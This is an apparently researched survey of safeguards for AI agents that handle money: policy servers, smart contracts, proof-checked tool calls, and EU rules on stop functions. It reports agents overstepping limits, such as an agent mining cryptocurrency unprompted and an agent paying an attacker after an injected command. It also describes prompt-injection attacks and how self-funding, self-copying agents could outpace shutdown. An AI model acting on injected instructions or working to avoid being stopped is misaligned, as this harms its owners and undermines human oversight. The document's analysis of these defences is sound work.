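A budget can make some narrower limits unnecessary. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system that runs an agent in a sealed environment and carries out a tool call only if the agent supplies a mathematical proof that the call respects the agreed terms. The system can work without a blockchain. The agent may make one payment of 900 dollars or nine of 100, as long as it proves each time that the total, including fees, stays within the budget. The agent has to find these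 proofs, which can take far more computation than checking them.

Terms in this system can also include a judgement. In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights for at most 2,000 euros, in hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. No formula can decide whether a hotel suits a family, so both sides choose a language model and a prompt in advance and agree to treat the model's rating as the truth. When the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, the system refuses because the model has not rated that hotel. The agent then requests a rating and gets a 5, which is too low, and a second request returns the same 5. The recorded rating gives both sides a definite answer, but AI judges make mistakes, and under this agreement a mistaken rating still counts as the truth. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement "cannot repair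 an agreement that says the wrong thing".

Rules can follow the owner's meaning more closely when they take into account more of what the agent has already done. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from Google that writes a separate policy for each task. If the owner asks the agent to refund whoever sent money last week, the agent must first read the list of transactions, and may then pay only someone on that list, and only the amount that person sent. A language model writes the policy from the owner's request and the tool descriptions, before the agent reads anything that an attacker could have planted.

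To test the policies, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and looked for any permitted route to the attacker's goal. On the short tasks in AgentDojo, the policies blocked 93–95% of 949 attacks, compared with 83–87% for a simple list of permitted tools. On Toolathlon, where tasks take dozens of steps, the policies blocked 65% of 212 attacks in the one full run, twice as many as the list did, but more than a third of the attacks remained possible.

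The policies also block legitimate work. Agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with a policy than without one. One policy, for instance, required the name "London Luxury Hotel", but the hotel was listed in the database as "London Luxury". Vague requests lead to loose policies, so a manager who asks only for "some decent brackets, soon" gets little protection. Tiffany and colleagues conclude that, in general, no policy permits only appropriate behaviour.

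Keeping such a history in a smart contract adds another cost, because storing one new value on Ethereum uses about 22,000 units of gas, or roughly 55 cents at the prices used earlier. A rule that depends on the agent's searches or emails needs an entry for each one. The entries also have to be true, and *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a study of monitors that check an agent's history, treats reliable records of where data came from as a prerequisite. If the agent reports its own check of a vendor against the catalogue, a hijacked agent can report a check that never happened. Xiao and colleagues' monitor takes its record from the tool calls, so it can enforce a rule like "no refund without prior approval" without relying on the agent's account. A smart contract would need a gateway to report those calls to it.

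Human review can catch problems that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee. In the system Papper describes, a person can look into unusually fast spending and then raise the limit or approve a one-off top-up. But reviewing 40 purchases a day at two minutes each takes an hour and twenty minutes, and the reviewer will probably give the fortieth less attention than the first.

The agent could ask only about doubtful purchases, but current models are poor at deciding which ones those are. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, gave sixteen models shopping tasks and asked fifteen people to play the shopper and choose "don't buy", "confirm first" or "buy automatically" for each case. The models often bought products when the people wanted the agent to ask first, even when a model had noted that important product information was missing. The models' instructions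 pushed them towards buying by stating that the shopper did not want interruptions and that a recommendation alone left the task unfinished, but real owners may well give similar instructions.

The people also disagreed with each other, so no single threshold would suit everyone. Shimizu and colleagues found that a simple program could learn a person's threshold from 30 to 40 of their decisions. For the median person, it was right about 79% of the time on new cases, which was better than any combination of model and prompt the researchers tried. What it learned about clothes did not carry over to hotels, so if the bicycle maker trained such a program on bracket orders, it would probably need new examples for credit reports. At 79% accuracy, the program would still get about one decision in five wrong, either by sending the manager a needless question or by letting through a purchase the manager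 would have wanted to see.

A contract can make the review compulsory by holding every deposit above 500 dollars until the manager signs. The order for the rust-prone brackets would then go to the manager if the supplier asked for a deposit of 800 dollars, but not if it asked for 400. Even at 800 dollars, the manager would be unlikely to notice the problem unless the approval request mentioned the steel.

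## When does a blockchain control agents better than an ordinary server?

A policy server, an ordinary program that decides whether each of an agent's tool calls may run, could hold the bicycle maker's large deposits until the manager signs, without a blockchain. It can also cap spending, withdraw permissions and keep a log. A smart contract costs more to run, so it is worth using only if it offers something the server can't.

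### What an ordinary server can do

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype policy server called AgenticRei. It intercepts every tool call and every message to another agent, and identifies the actor, the action and its target. A policy engine then looks for a rule that permits the action. If the engine finds none, crashes or takes too long, the action does not run.

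A decision took less than 10 milliseconds on a single machine. The contract check in Jan and colleagues' Hyperledger Fabric test took at least 35 times as long.

The server's rules can also be more elaborate than those in most contracts. One example rule forbids agents to export regulated data unless they have a credential from a compliance authority named in the policy. The prototype matches the issuer's name but does not yet verify a signature. Another rule lets an agent install software but requires it to notify the head of security. The server sets a deadline for the notice and alerts someone if the deadline passes. A contract could store the deadline but could not send the alert by itself.

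AgenticRei logs the rule behind each decision and a cryptographic fingerprint of the policy then in force. The log is meant to be append-only, but Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that it is not tamper-evident, so an administrator with access to the files could rewrite it undetected.

A common remedy is a hash chain. The fingerprint *h*ᵢ stored with each entry *e*ᵢ also depends on the fingerprint before it:

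$$h_i = H(e_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

Changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. An administrator who controls the whole log can recompute them all, so the chain of fingerprints helps only if somebody else has kept a recent one. At the gas prices used earlier, the company could publish one fingerprint a day on Ethereum for about $1.08, while recording 2,000 tool calls a day individually would cost about $2,150.

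The daily fingerprint would reveal later changes to the log, but it wouldn't show that the original entries were true. It also wouldn't stop an administrator from raising the purchasing agent's limit at noon, letting a payment through and restoring the old limit at one o'clock. If the administrator turned off logging for that hour, an auditor might never find out.

### What the blockchain adds

With a custody contract, raising the limit takes a transaction that anyone can read, so nobody can do it secretly. If the contract requires two of three keyholders to approve the change, the administrator can't make it alone. That protection depends on who holds the keys. A contract that one manager can upgrade is about as easy to change as a server, although the change leaves a record.

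A server can also give different people different answers. Suppose the bicycle maker's server shows each of two suppliers that 800 dollars is reserved for their order, but it is the same 800 dollars. Neither supplier can detect from the reply alone that it is false. If the money is in a contract, both can read the same balance and reservations.

Organisations that let each other's agents into their systems could share an identity system, but *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) finds that all such systems depend on central coordination or on arrangements made outside them. This leaves a single point that an attacker can compromise, and no tamper-evident record of which organisations belong to the group. The paper proposes keeping ordinary access control and putting the group's governance on a shared ledger.

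A blockchain has the clearest advantage over an ordinary server when the assets are on the blockchain, because a thief with a copied key can bypass a policy server but not a check in the contract that holds the money.

Compared with a server, a blockchain adds fees and delay and reduces privacy. Mistakes are also harder to repair. A server's administrator can correct a faulty rule in minutes and restore damaged records from a backup. Correcting a contract may require an upgrade with a week's timelock, and any payments it wrongly allowed are final. But an administrator who can correct a rule in minutes can also change one secretly, so a design that prevents secret changes also gives up some of the ability to make quick corrections.

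### BlockA2A puts access control on a blockchain

*BlockA2A* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses smart contracts to control what agents from different organisations may do with each other's resources. An agent that wants to read a shared file sends the contract its identifier, the file's address and the action "read". The contract looks up the rule for that file and action. The rule might require that the agent has an engineer's role, the time is between 9 and 5, and the threat level is no higher than medium. If the agent qualifies, it gets a token with an expiry time, which it presents to the computer that holds the file.

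This is an approval contract because the computer with the file has to obey it. The design also has the contract sign the token, which a contract cannot do without a private key. Either a server would have to sign the token instead, or the computer with the file would have to look up the token on the blockchain.

Other BlockA2A contracts register agents and track the stages of a shared workflow. For example, an order can move from "created" to "production scheduled" only after payment. Monitoring software can change these contracts to halt a task or revoke an agent's permissions. The team timed each operation and averaged the results over ten runs.

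| Operation | Time |
|---|---|
| Issue an access token | 26.5 ms |
| Check a token off the blockchain | 7.0 ms |
| Move a task to its next stage | 64.0 ms |
| Halt a task after tampering | 87.0 ms |
| Revoke a permission | 91.8 ms |

These times leave out most of the delay on a real blockchain. The team ran the tests on one computer with Hardhat, a test network for developers that by default runs each transaction as soon as it arrives. On Ethereum, the revocation could wait 12 seconds for a block, about 130 times the measured figure. The measurement also ends once the contract and its log have changed. If the computer that holds the file checks only a token's signature and expiry time, an agent can keep using a token it received before the revocation.

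The evidence that BlockA2A stops attacks is weaker still. Zou and colleagues explain how the system should respond to ten kinds of attack but report no success rates. To counter prompt injection, for example, BlockA2A compares a message's fingerprint with the one on the blockchain. This would catch changes made to the message in transit, but not a malicious instruction that the supplier included from the start, because the fingerprints would match.

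The paper claims three advantages over conventional access control: rules that respond to circumstances such as the threat level, permissions for one action on one resource, and no need for a central policy server, which would confine each organisation to its own system. An ordinary server can provide the first two just as well, so only the third is a reason to use a blockchain, and it applies only when several organisations are involved.

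### Why its designers removed the blockchain

A year later, most of the same team published a successor that doesn't need a blockchain. In *InterSAGE*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) write that BlockA2A's transactions were slow and cost gas, and that all participants had to share one ledger. This limited it to settings where blockchain nodes were available and affordable. The complaint about speed seems to conflict with BlockA2A's figures in milliseconds, but those figures excluded the network delays that a real deployment would have.

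In InterSAGE a registry signs an identity card for each agent. The card lists the most that the agent may ever do. When agent *A* asks to work with agent *B*, the permissions for their session are

$$S_{\text{session}} = S_{\text{policy}} \cap S_A \cap S_B$$

where *S_A* and *S_B* are the permissions on the two cards and *S*_policy is what *B*'s own access policy allows. Suppose the purchasing agent's card lets it read shipping records and place orders, while the customs agent's card lets it read shipping records and file customs forms. In a session together they may only read shipping records. This remains true if somebody misconfigures the customs agent's policy to allow everything, because the policy can remove permissions but not add them. An agent that creates a helper can likewise give it only permissions from its own card, and revoking the agent's card also revokes the helper's.

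Each agent's actions go into a hash-chained log. Protected software signs the entries with a key that the agent cannot access, so an attacker who hijacks the language model cannot forge old entries.

Zou and colleagues compare the two systems in several failure scenarios. They judge that BlockA2A also withstands a policy misconfigured to allow every tool and an attempt to rewrite old logs. They removed the blockchain because it was hard to deploy, and their comparison does not suggest that it had failed at security.

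Replacing the blockchain also means trusting something else. InterSAGE assumes an honest registry and acknowledges that a compromise of the registry "would be catastrophic". Several linked registries could share the job, or the registry could run on a distributed ledger, which would bring back some of the delay. The log has a similar weakness if a company runs the protected software for its own agents, because a rival may distrust that company. InterSAGE has no published benchmarks or formal proofs yet, so the case for it rests on its design.

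### Proof-Carrying Contracts

Ciliberto and colleagues try to make enforcement trustworthy to both sides without putting it on a blockchain. In their travel agreement between a family and an agency, described earlier, the agency's agent runs in a sealed environment called the Airlock. The Airlock holds the family's passport and a 300-euro fee for the agency, and the agent can reach the outside world only through the tools named in the contract.

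The agent writes the proof for each tool call in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, but the Airlock itself works out what the agent has to prove. Let *C*(*s*) mean that state *s* respects the contract, let *v* be the information the agent can see, and let *D*(*s*, *s*′) mean that the call might lead from *s* to *s*′. Leaving aside changes that happen while the proof is being prepared, the statement is

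$$\forall s:\; \bigl(C(s)\land \mathrm{View}(s)=v\bigr)\Rightarrow \Bigl(\exists s'\,D(s,s')\;\land\;\forall s'\,\bigl(D(s,s')\Rightarrow C(s')\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Every possible result of the call must satisfy the contract, regardless of any facts hidden from the agent. Requiring that some *s*′ exists blocks calls that the tool's description doesn't cover. Those calls would otherwise pass automatically because they have no described results to check.

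The travel contract sets a 2,000-euro budget and a minimum hotel rating of 7, and it lets the agent send the passport only to the consulate. During the job, the agent downloads an email telling it to send the passport to "x@visa.io". It calls the tool for sending the passport and attaches a proof. The proof cannot be valid, because the call could disclose the passport to an address other than the consulate's, so the Airlock rejects the call. The Airlock does not have to recognise the email as an attack, and the agent cannot send the passport another way because it never receives the file's contents.

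Booking the Hotel Aurora goes better. The agent requests a rating and gets an 8. It has not yet committed any money when it asks to book one night for 900 euros, including any fees, so the total cannot exceed 900 euros whether the booking succeeds or fails. The rating is high enough, and the booking doesn't disclose the passport. A one-line proof covering the possible results is enough for the Airlock to make the booking.

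An ordinary policy server could have handled both calls, since checking them takes only a list and some arithmetic. Proofs are more useful when no program can decide in general whether an action is safe, because the Airlock only has to check the agent's proof. But if the agent can't find a proof in time, the call will not run, even if it is safe.

Ciliberto and colleagues write that a smart contract controls what happens on a blockchain, whereas their system, the Airlock, controls bookings, documents and payments elsewhere and can use a blockchain as one way to pay. The Airlock can also act on its own. Once the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and that the visa has been granted, the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family again. If the visa is refused or 30 days pass, it refunds the fee without waiting for anyone to call it.

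Neither side has to trust the agent, but both have to trust that:

- the proof checker accepts only valid proofs;
- the Airlock runs its published program, and its automatic steps also respect the contract;
- the agent has no other route to the passport, the money or the booking services;
- the tool descriptions include everything the tools might do;
- the Airlock's records match the world, so that a "confirmed" room is really reserved;
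- the clauses express what the two sides meant.

The parties can assign responsibility for these assumptions. For example, a payment company might be responsible for controlling access to its accounts, and a hotel for honouring reservations. Assigning responsibility determines who pays if an assumption fails, but does not prevent the failure.

Anyone may host the Airlock, because both sides use hardware attestation to check which program it is running. The forged attestations described earlier show that this check is a weak safeguard against a host with physical access to the machine, so the family would have good reason to object if the travel agency kept the Airlock in its own office. A public blockchain avoids this problem, because tampering with one computer does not change the result.

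Lean has checked the system's main theorems, but nobody has yet shown that the system works well for real tasks. Ciliberto and colleagues leave it to later work to measure whether agents find the proofs in time and whether the system costs less than other safeguards.

### Simple limits on the chain, judgement off it

Gong places hard limits near the wallet and judgement off the blockchain because on-chain controls are easier to enforce and inspect but can be "rigid, expensive and too public for institutional policies". The limits in the wallet must hold even if the software directing the agent misbehaves. The table applies this division to the purchasing agent.

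| Where the control runs | What it decides | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Contract in the wallet | Daily cap, permitted suppliers, expiry, revocation | The agent may be able to spend everything in the wallet |
| Rules engine on a server | Highest price per bracket, which orders need two quotes | The contract's limits still apply |
| Language model or person | Whether the steel is suitable, whether a supplier's story makes sense | Both sets of fixed rules still apply |

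The server can repeat the contract's checks with stricter limits. If the server allows 500 dollars a day and the contract allows 1,000, an intruder who takes over the server can spend up to 1,000 dollars a day at the permitted suppliers. The company can also store the highest price it will pay per bracket on the server, where suppliers can't read it.

Gong also suggests using fingerprints of policies, which would let an auditor confirm later which version of the private rules applied. If a fingerprint is on a public blockchain and the rule is only a maximum price, a supplier could compute the fingerprint of every likely price and look for a match, so the company should add a long random number to the rule before computing its fingerprint.

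Under this division, most of the evidence about a purchase is also kept off the chain. The blockchain shows that 800 dollars went to a supplier, but not why. Gong proposes that the company explain the payment with a linked record of the agent's mandate and budget, the quote, the policy version, the delivery receipt and any referral to a person. No common standard for such records exists yet. Gong's division is an untested proposal, although Ghosh's wallet guard has a similar structure, with a server that chooses limits and a contract that enforces them.

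### Three cases

**One firm's internal agents.** If the bicycle maker's agents only answer customers and update its own database, an ordinary policy server suits them best. The company owns the agents, the data and the server, and doesn't need to convince any outsider that its rules are fair. A blockchain would add delay without controlling the database any more firmly. In the Fabric experiment, too, an ordinary program could have blocked the same unsafe actions. The main danger is a dishonest or careless administrator. To guard against this, the company can require two people to approve each rule change. It can also email the log's latest fingerprint to its auditor every evening, which costs nothing.

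Suppose three rival bicycle makers buy steel together and store it in one warehouse. Their agents order from the shared stock, and no firm may take more than 40% in a month. Existing protocols do not settle who enforces such a rule. *Federating Trust Perimeters* points out that Agent2Agent, a protocol for agents of different organisations, leaves authorisation to whoever implements it. If one firm runs the policy server, the other two have to trust it to count its own orders correctly.

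A shared contract can help here because no single owner can impose rules on everyone else, which is much the same reason AgentCity puts its rules on a blockchain. Each firm could run part of a members-only blockchain, with two of the three firms needed to change the limit. But if the firms all trust their trade association or the warehouse company, that organisation could run an ordinary server for less money. Even with a blockchain, the firms depend on the warehouse to obey the contract, because the contract can't control the physical steel. The firms are also competitors, and a members-only blockchain hides their orders only from the public, so they would need encryption or private channels to hide them from each other.

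A smart account should enforce the limits on an agent that trades 50,000 dollars' worth of stablecoins. Every trade is already a blockchain transaction, so a simple check adds little delay and usually a modest fee. A thief with the agent's key cannot avoid the check. A server is still useful for private rules, lists of fraudulent addresses and totals across several blockchains. If the agent may deposit the coins at an exchange, the owner needs separate limits there, because the exchange's servers control the money once it arrives.

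## Can running on a blockchain make an agent harder to stop?

If the bicycle maker's agent publishes a contract of its own, the bicycle maker may be unable to rewrite it, just as the agent cannot rewrite the contract that limits its spending.

Suppose the purchasing agent publishes a contract that pools deposits from several small firms for a bulk order of steel, but a mistake in the agent's code means firms can pay in and never get their money out. The bicycle maker revokes the agent's keys and switches off its server within the hour. The contract keeps accepting deposits, because it runs whenever someone calls it and needs nothing from the agent. Unless the agent included a pause switch or a way to replace the code, nobody can close the contract, and any firm that misses the bicycle maker's warning can still lose money.

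### The DAO

Ethereum's users faced a much larger version of this problem in 2016. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract, and investors bought about 1.15 billion of its tokens with ETH. On 17 June, before the fund had financed any projects, an attacker used a flaw in its code to take about a third of the money, according to legal commentary on LexBlog. No authority could simply return the money, and Fortune (2016) reported that a group of friendly hackers tried to steal it back, with partial success.

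The remaining option was a hard fork, a change to Ethereum's own rules that splits the network in two if some operators refuse to adopt it. Writing for the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, Wilcke (2016) set out the plan in *To fork or not to fork*. The new software would contain a list of accounts connected with The DAO. At a chosen block, it would move all their ETH to a recovery contract, where investors could claim 1 ETH for every 100 tokens. Wilcke wrote that no single organisation could make this decision and that "no decision is the right one". A community vote would decide whether Geth, a program for running the network, adopted the fork by default, but operators could choose the other option.

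The fork took place on 20 July. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that the fork had moved about 12 million ETH, including ETH from the friendly hackers' contract, and that about 85% of miners, who then added blocks to the chain, had switched to the new version. Opponents kept the old version running under the name Ethereum Classic. Their declaration of independence describes a blockchain "truly free from censorship, fraud or third party interference", although the theft was never reversed on that chain. Ethereum Classic was still running in November 2026.

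Recovering the money took 33 days and split the network. It also required the ETH to be in accounts that developers could list in advance, and Wilcke warned that the change would soon become impractical. Validators on smaller blockchains have acted faster, as Sui's did after the Cetus theft. But if an agent's faulty contract trapped $800 from each of a few dozen firms, hardly anyone would support changing a blockchain to get it back. Such a fork also moves only money, so the agent's language model would keep running.

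### Autonomy, anonymity and automaticity

Marino and Juels (2025) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* that such access creates new kinds of harm. In their main example, an owner tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it likes, and the agent publishes a contract that runs a pyramid scheme.

They call the first danger autonomy, meaning nobody can easily stop or undo what the agent does on the blockchain. The scheme may keep attracting victims even after the agent has stopped running. Anonymity makes it hard to trace the contract to the agent, or even to tell whether an agent or a person created it. Automaticity comes from the contract's guarantee to pay anyone who meets its conditions, so someone who would never trust the agent may still work for it.

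The real incidents that Marino and Juels cite are milder. An agent called Lobstar Wilde sent someone $450,000 worth of tokens instead of a $100 tip. Another, AIxbt, sent an attacker $100,000 worth of ETH after an injected command. A low spending cap in a smart account would have blocked both payments. In an incident closer to the pyramid scheme, an agent that Alibaba researchers were developing began mining cryptocurrency without being told to. None of these incidents involved an agent that its operators could not switch off.

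Marino and Juels acknowledge the objection that these are familiar blockchain crimes, now committed by agents. They reply that agents can operate on a larger scale, make mistakes, and seek money as a step towards other goals. The objection still has some force, since a person's fraudulent contract is just as hard to remove as an agent's. The larger change may be that more such contracts appear and that there is more often nobody to arrest.

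A contract that pays for something that happens off the blockchain also needs an oracle to run automatically. Allen and colleagues suggest that oracles using language models should refuse requests that appear to serve a crime. The model would need to see the contract's code, because a question about a news report can look harmless by itself. Such a filter would sometimes block legitimate contracts, and someone could set up a rival oracle without one.

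The remedies that Marino and Juels want researchers to study include:

- tests, before an agent's release, of whether it tends to create fraudulent contracts, and whether an agent without a wallet could learn to use one;
- spending limits, reversible transactions and wallets that need a human signature;
- monitoring of agents' accounts, with human approval for unusual payments;
- stop functions in the contracts that agents publish.

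A stop function would solve the problem with the steel deposits if the manager controlled it. The company could enforce this by giving the agent a publishing tool that accepts only templates with a pause switch. This remedy is more promising against mistakes than against deliberate harm, because Marino and Juels also expect that some agents could build their own tools, and an agent running a fraud would have good reason to leave the switch out.

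They would also apply these restrictions only to agents, so that other blockchain users accept the restrictions. This is hard to reconcile with their point about anonymity, because nobody can restrict agents' accounts without knowing which accounts belong to agents.

### A wallet does not make an agent independent

A contract needs only the blockchain to keep running, but an agent also needs somewhere to run its language model. This is normally a server, because running a large model on a public blockchain would cost far too much.

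Allen and colleagues separate two meanings of "autonomy" that advertisements for agent wallets tend to mix up. Intelligence autonomy is the ability to act on one's own perception and learning, which today's agents have to a substantial degree. Execution autonomy is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown, which is what people usually mean when they call smart contracts autonomous. A wallet gives an agent automation, but neither kind of autonomy. The agent can pay without asking a person each time, which ordinary financial software can also do. If the purchasing agent had a million dollars in its wallet and the manager switched off its server, the agent would stop and the money would stay in the wallet.

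*VET Your Agent* (2025) likewise calls today's autonomous agents "autonomous only in name", because whoever runs the host computer can override or impersonate them. It aims to let outsiders verify that an output came from the agent and not from its host. This would expose an impersonation, but the host could still turn the agent off. A trusted execution environment can also hide the agent's key from the host, but Allen and colleagues warn that the host can still interrupt the program and restart it from an earlier state, which erases whatever the agent has stored in memory since then.

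### What independence would take

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that to escape this dependence, an agent would have to work without supervision, earn enough to pay its own costs, keep running if it loses any one host, and adapt when markets or platforms change. The paper arranges these abilities in four levels.

At level 1, a person pays for everything and can end the agent by closing an account. An agent at level 2 supports itself, which requires its expected revenue *R* to cover its operating costs:

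$$\mathbb{E}[R]\ge C_{\text{op}}$$

The agent still runs on one host, which can shut it down no matter how much money the agent has. At level 3, the agent can start copies of itself on other hosts, and at level 4 it can also revise its own methods.

Level 3 matters most for anyone trying to stop an agent. Qu and colleagues expect the copies to persist if new ones appear faster than others remove them:

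$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}}>\lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

If hosts remove four copies a day and the agent can start only three, it eventually disappears. Hosts can therefore help stop the agent by removing copies faster or by making new ones harder to start. The governance measures that Qu and colleagues suggest mostly do the latter. They include watching for unusual automated purchases of computing, adding costs to fully automated participation, and checking for a human at sensitive points.

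Qu and colleagues think fully self-sovereign agents could appear soon, but acknowledge that none exists yet. Money is one obstacle. They cite an agent that reportedly earned about 200 dollars in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts, and a different system that costs about a dollar an hour to run, or 168 dollars a week. The difference is about 32 dollars a week, but the earnings figure comes from a LinkedIn post and the running costs may leave out other services. They also cite a 2025 benchmark in which agents completed only 2.5% of freelance projects. Agents have improved so much since then that the figure is a poor guide to what they could earn in late 2026.

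Developers may also want to keep some control. Qu and colleagues expect early self-copying agents to share a wallet with their developer or pay part of their surplus into one, because that is how the developer profits. With a fully shared wallet, the developer could cut off the agents' funds. But some developers would profit from making their agents less dependent on any one platform, because a ban would then be less likely to end the agents' income. Others might release such agents as an experiment.

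*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), which describes a blockchain identity for an autonomous agent, warns that features can be more dangerous together than separately. An agent that earns its own money can no longer be ended by its funder. Sealing its key takes another control away from its operator, and copying it creates more agents without these controls. The agent would still depend on the blockchain, but no single operator could halt it. The paper therefore requires a mechanism for voting to pause the agent before it is given both self-funding and copying.

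### What Spore.fun showed

The closest thing to a field test is Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala Network launched on 25 December 2024. Phala supplies computing inside trusted execution environments. Each agent issued a memecoin, promoted it on X, and was meant to pay for its computing from the proceeds. If the coin's total value reached $500,000, the agent could create offspring with slightly different settings. If the coin didn't reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent was supposed to delete itself.

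*Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) traces the experiment through blockchain records, interviews with its developers and 17,214 posts by the original agent. Agents raised money and reproduced without a person starting each step, producing 13 offspring over four further generations. By 18 May 2025, only the original agent was still alive, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

Hu and Rong found quite a lot of intervention in how the agents evolved, although Phala advertises that they evolve "without human intervention". Automated traders bought up new coins the moment they appeared, and the developers had to change the launch procedure to keep later generations alive. The developers also had a kill switch that could end any agent. X limited how often the agents could post, required a phone number for developer access, and could suspend the agents' accounts. Hu and Rong conclude that the agents'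 independence was "provisional".

The experiment shows that software can raise money from speculators and spend it on staying online. It is weaker evidence that agents can support themselves for long, because these agents' income depended on a craze for memecoins. Their offspring also ran on Phala's network, so creating more agents did not end their dependence on that host. Hu and Rong report no test of whether an agent could survive a determined attempt to shut it down.

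### Who can still stop an agent

An agent that pays its own bills still has to buy things from others, and several of them can refuse.

| Who can refuse | What they can cut off | Where their control ends |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Access to its commercial models | Models whose weights are already public |
| Host | The server that runs the agent | Copies on other hosts |
| Stablecoin issuer | Transfers of its own coin | Cryptocurrencies that have no issuer |
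| Exchange | Trades and conversion into ordinary money on its platform | Exchanges with weaker checks, and sellers that accept cryptocurrency directly |

The agents built so far can still be stopped. Spore.fun's developers could shut theirs down at will, and an agent that runs on a single host stops if the host switches it off. Marino and Juels accept that the remaining points of control would make the harms less severe, and several of their remedies rely on them.

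Qu and colleagues reply that central control can make self-sovereign agents rarer but cannot rule them out. This seems right for an agent at level 3, which needs only one willing host, while those trying to stop it have to persuade or compel every host to refuse it. But the agent needs a model, a host and a way to pay, all at once, so it would stop if it lost every supplier of any one of them. Keeping such agents rare would also prevent much of the harm, though Qu and colleagues point out that early computer viruses were rare too.

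Sometimes the person who could stop an agent is missing. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design, describes agents that continue trading after their owners die or lose their keys. In this scenario, an agent that runs out of money stops only until someone pays its costs, which anyone can do even years later. Hu and Fangting expect control to move to the services around the blockchain, where websites can delist the agent, issuers can freeze its coins and oracles can refuse to serve it.

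Their fictional remedy is a 2035 standard that requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. They acknowledge that thieves could exploit the standard by having a living owner declared dead, and that an agent could evade it by arranging a fake human heir and in effect inheriting itself.

A short-lived session key expires even if nobody has taken over responsibility for revoking it. If the manager's software stops renewing the key, the purchasing agent soon loses access to the company's smart account, but not to any money it has already moved to its own wallet.

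## What do laws require of stop functions for contracts and agents?

Marino and Juels want the contracts that agents publish to have stop functions. The European Union already requires them in a small class of smart contracts, but may soon drop the requirement. Other laws give the power to stop to the people who oversee an AI system, or to the company that issues a stablecoin. How far each of these laws applies to the bicycle maker's purchasing agent depends on its wording.

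### Article 36 of the EU Data Act

The Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, regulates who may get and use data. Its Article 36 covers smart contracts that carry out an agreement to make data available. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, contains these requirements:

| Requirement | Meaning for the contract |
|---|---|
| Robustness | The code avoids errors and withstands manipulation by outsiders |
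| Safe termination and interruption | Transactions can be stopped, and the contract has internal functions to reset, stop or interrupt it |
| Archiving and continuity | An auditor can still examine the transactions, logic and code after a shutdown |
| Access control | Strict checks limit who can use the contract and who can govern it |
| Consistency | The code matches the data-sharing agreement |

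Archiving is easy on a public blockchain because it already keeps the code and every transaction. An ordinary pause switch would probably satisfy the stop-function requirement, provided it doesn't expire as Balancer's did, since Article 36 makes no exception for contracts that can no longer be paused.

The duties fall on the vendor of the application that uses the contract or, if there is no vendor, on whoever deploys such contracts for others as a business. That party must assess its own contract and issue an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for compliance. The Act's recital 104 exempts contracts that a firm develops in-house only for its own use. The bicycle maker's custody contract is therefore exempt, and it would fall outside Article 36 anyway because it pays for steel and does not share data. But a software company would have to comply if it sold the bicycle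 maker a contract that gave the customs agent's firm access to the maker's shipping records.

A policy server might have to comply with the EU Data Act's rules on smart contracts even if it doesn't use a blockchain. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, explains in *smart contract* that the Act uses the term for computer programs that automatically execute all or part of a contract. The Act's definition also requires electronic records whose integrity and order the program protects, so a policy server with a hash-chained log might qualify.

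The recital adds that the power to interrupt a contract implies "mutual consent" by the parties to the data-sharing agreement. If each halt needed fresh consent, the customs agent's firm could refuse and keep the contract running while its agent copied the customer list. It makes more sense for the parties to agree beforehand who may stop the contract and on what grounds.

### The proposal to delete Article 36

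The law firm Osborne Clarke's page *What are the implications of the EU Data Act* reports that the blockchain industry objected to this "kill switch" from early on. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed deleting Article 36 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws.

The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), the member states' draft negotiating position of June 2026, kept the deletion and included the Commission's reasons for it. No harmonised standards existed, the Act left terms such as "robustness" undefined, and it was unclear how vendors should assess their own contracts. A compulsory stop function might also be incompatible with public blockchains "built on immutable ledgers".

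The complaint about standards is stronger than the point about immutable ledgers. A vendor cannot easily certify that it meets a test nobody has defined, whereas a contract on a permanent ledger can still have a pause switch. However, the requirement conflicts with contracts that deliberately have no administrator, because somebody would have to hold the stop key and users would have to trust that person not to misuse it.

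Brando Benifei, rapporteur for Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, opposed the deletion. The European Parliament's *Draft opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026) argues that legislators should deal with the legal uncertainty but keep minimum requirements for security, interoperability, control and auditing. The draft is meant for the two committees in charge of the proposal and does not commit Parliament.

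The member states agreed their position on the whole package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Lexie White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that final negotiations cannot begin until Parliament agrees its own position. Article 36 was therefore still law at the beginning of December 2026. A company that sells data-sharing contracts still has to include a stop function, though this requirement may soon end.

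### Would a pause satisfy the AI Act?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is about systems that use AI, whether or not they involve a contract. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions;
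- remain aware of the tendency to trust its output too much;
- interpret that output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state".

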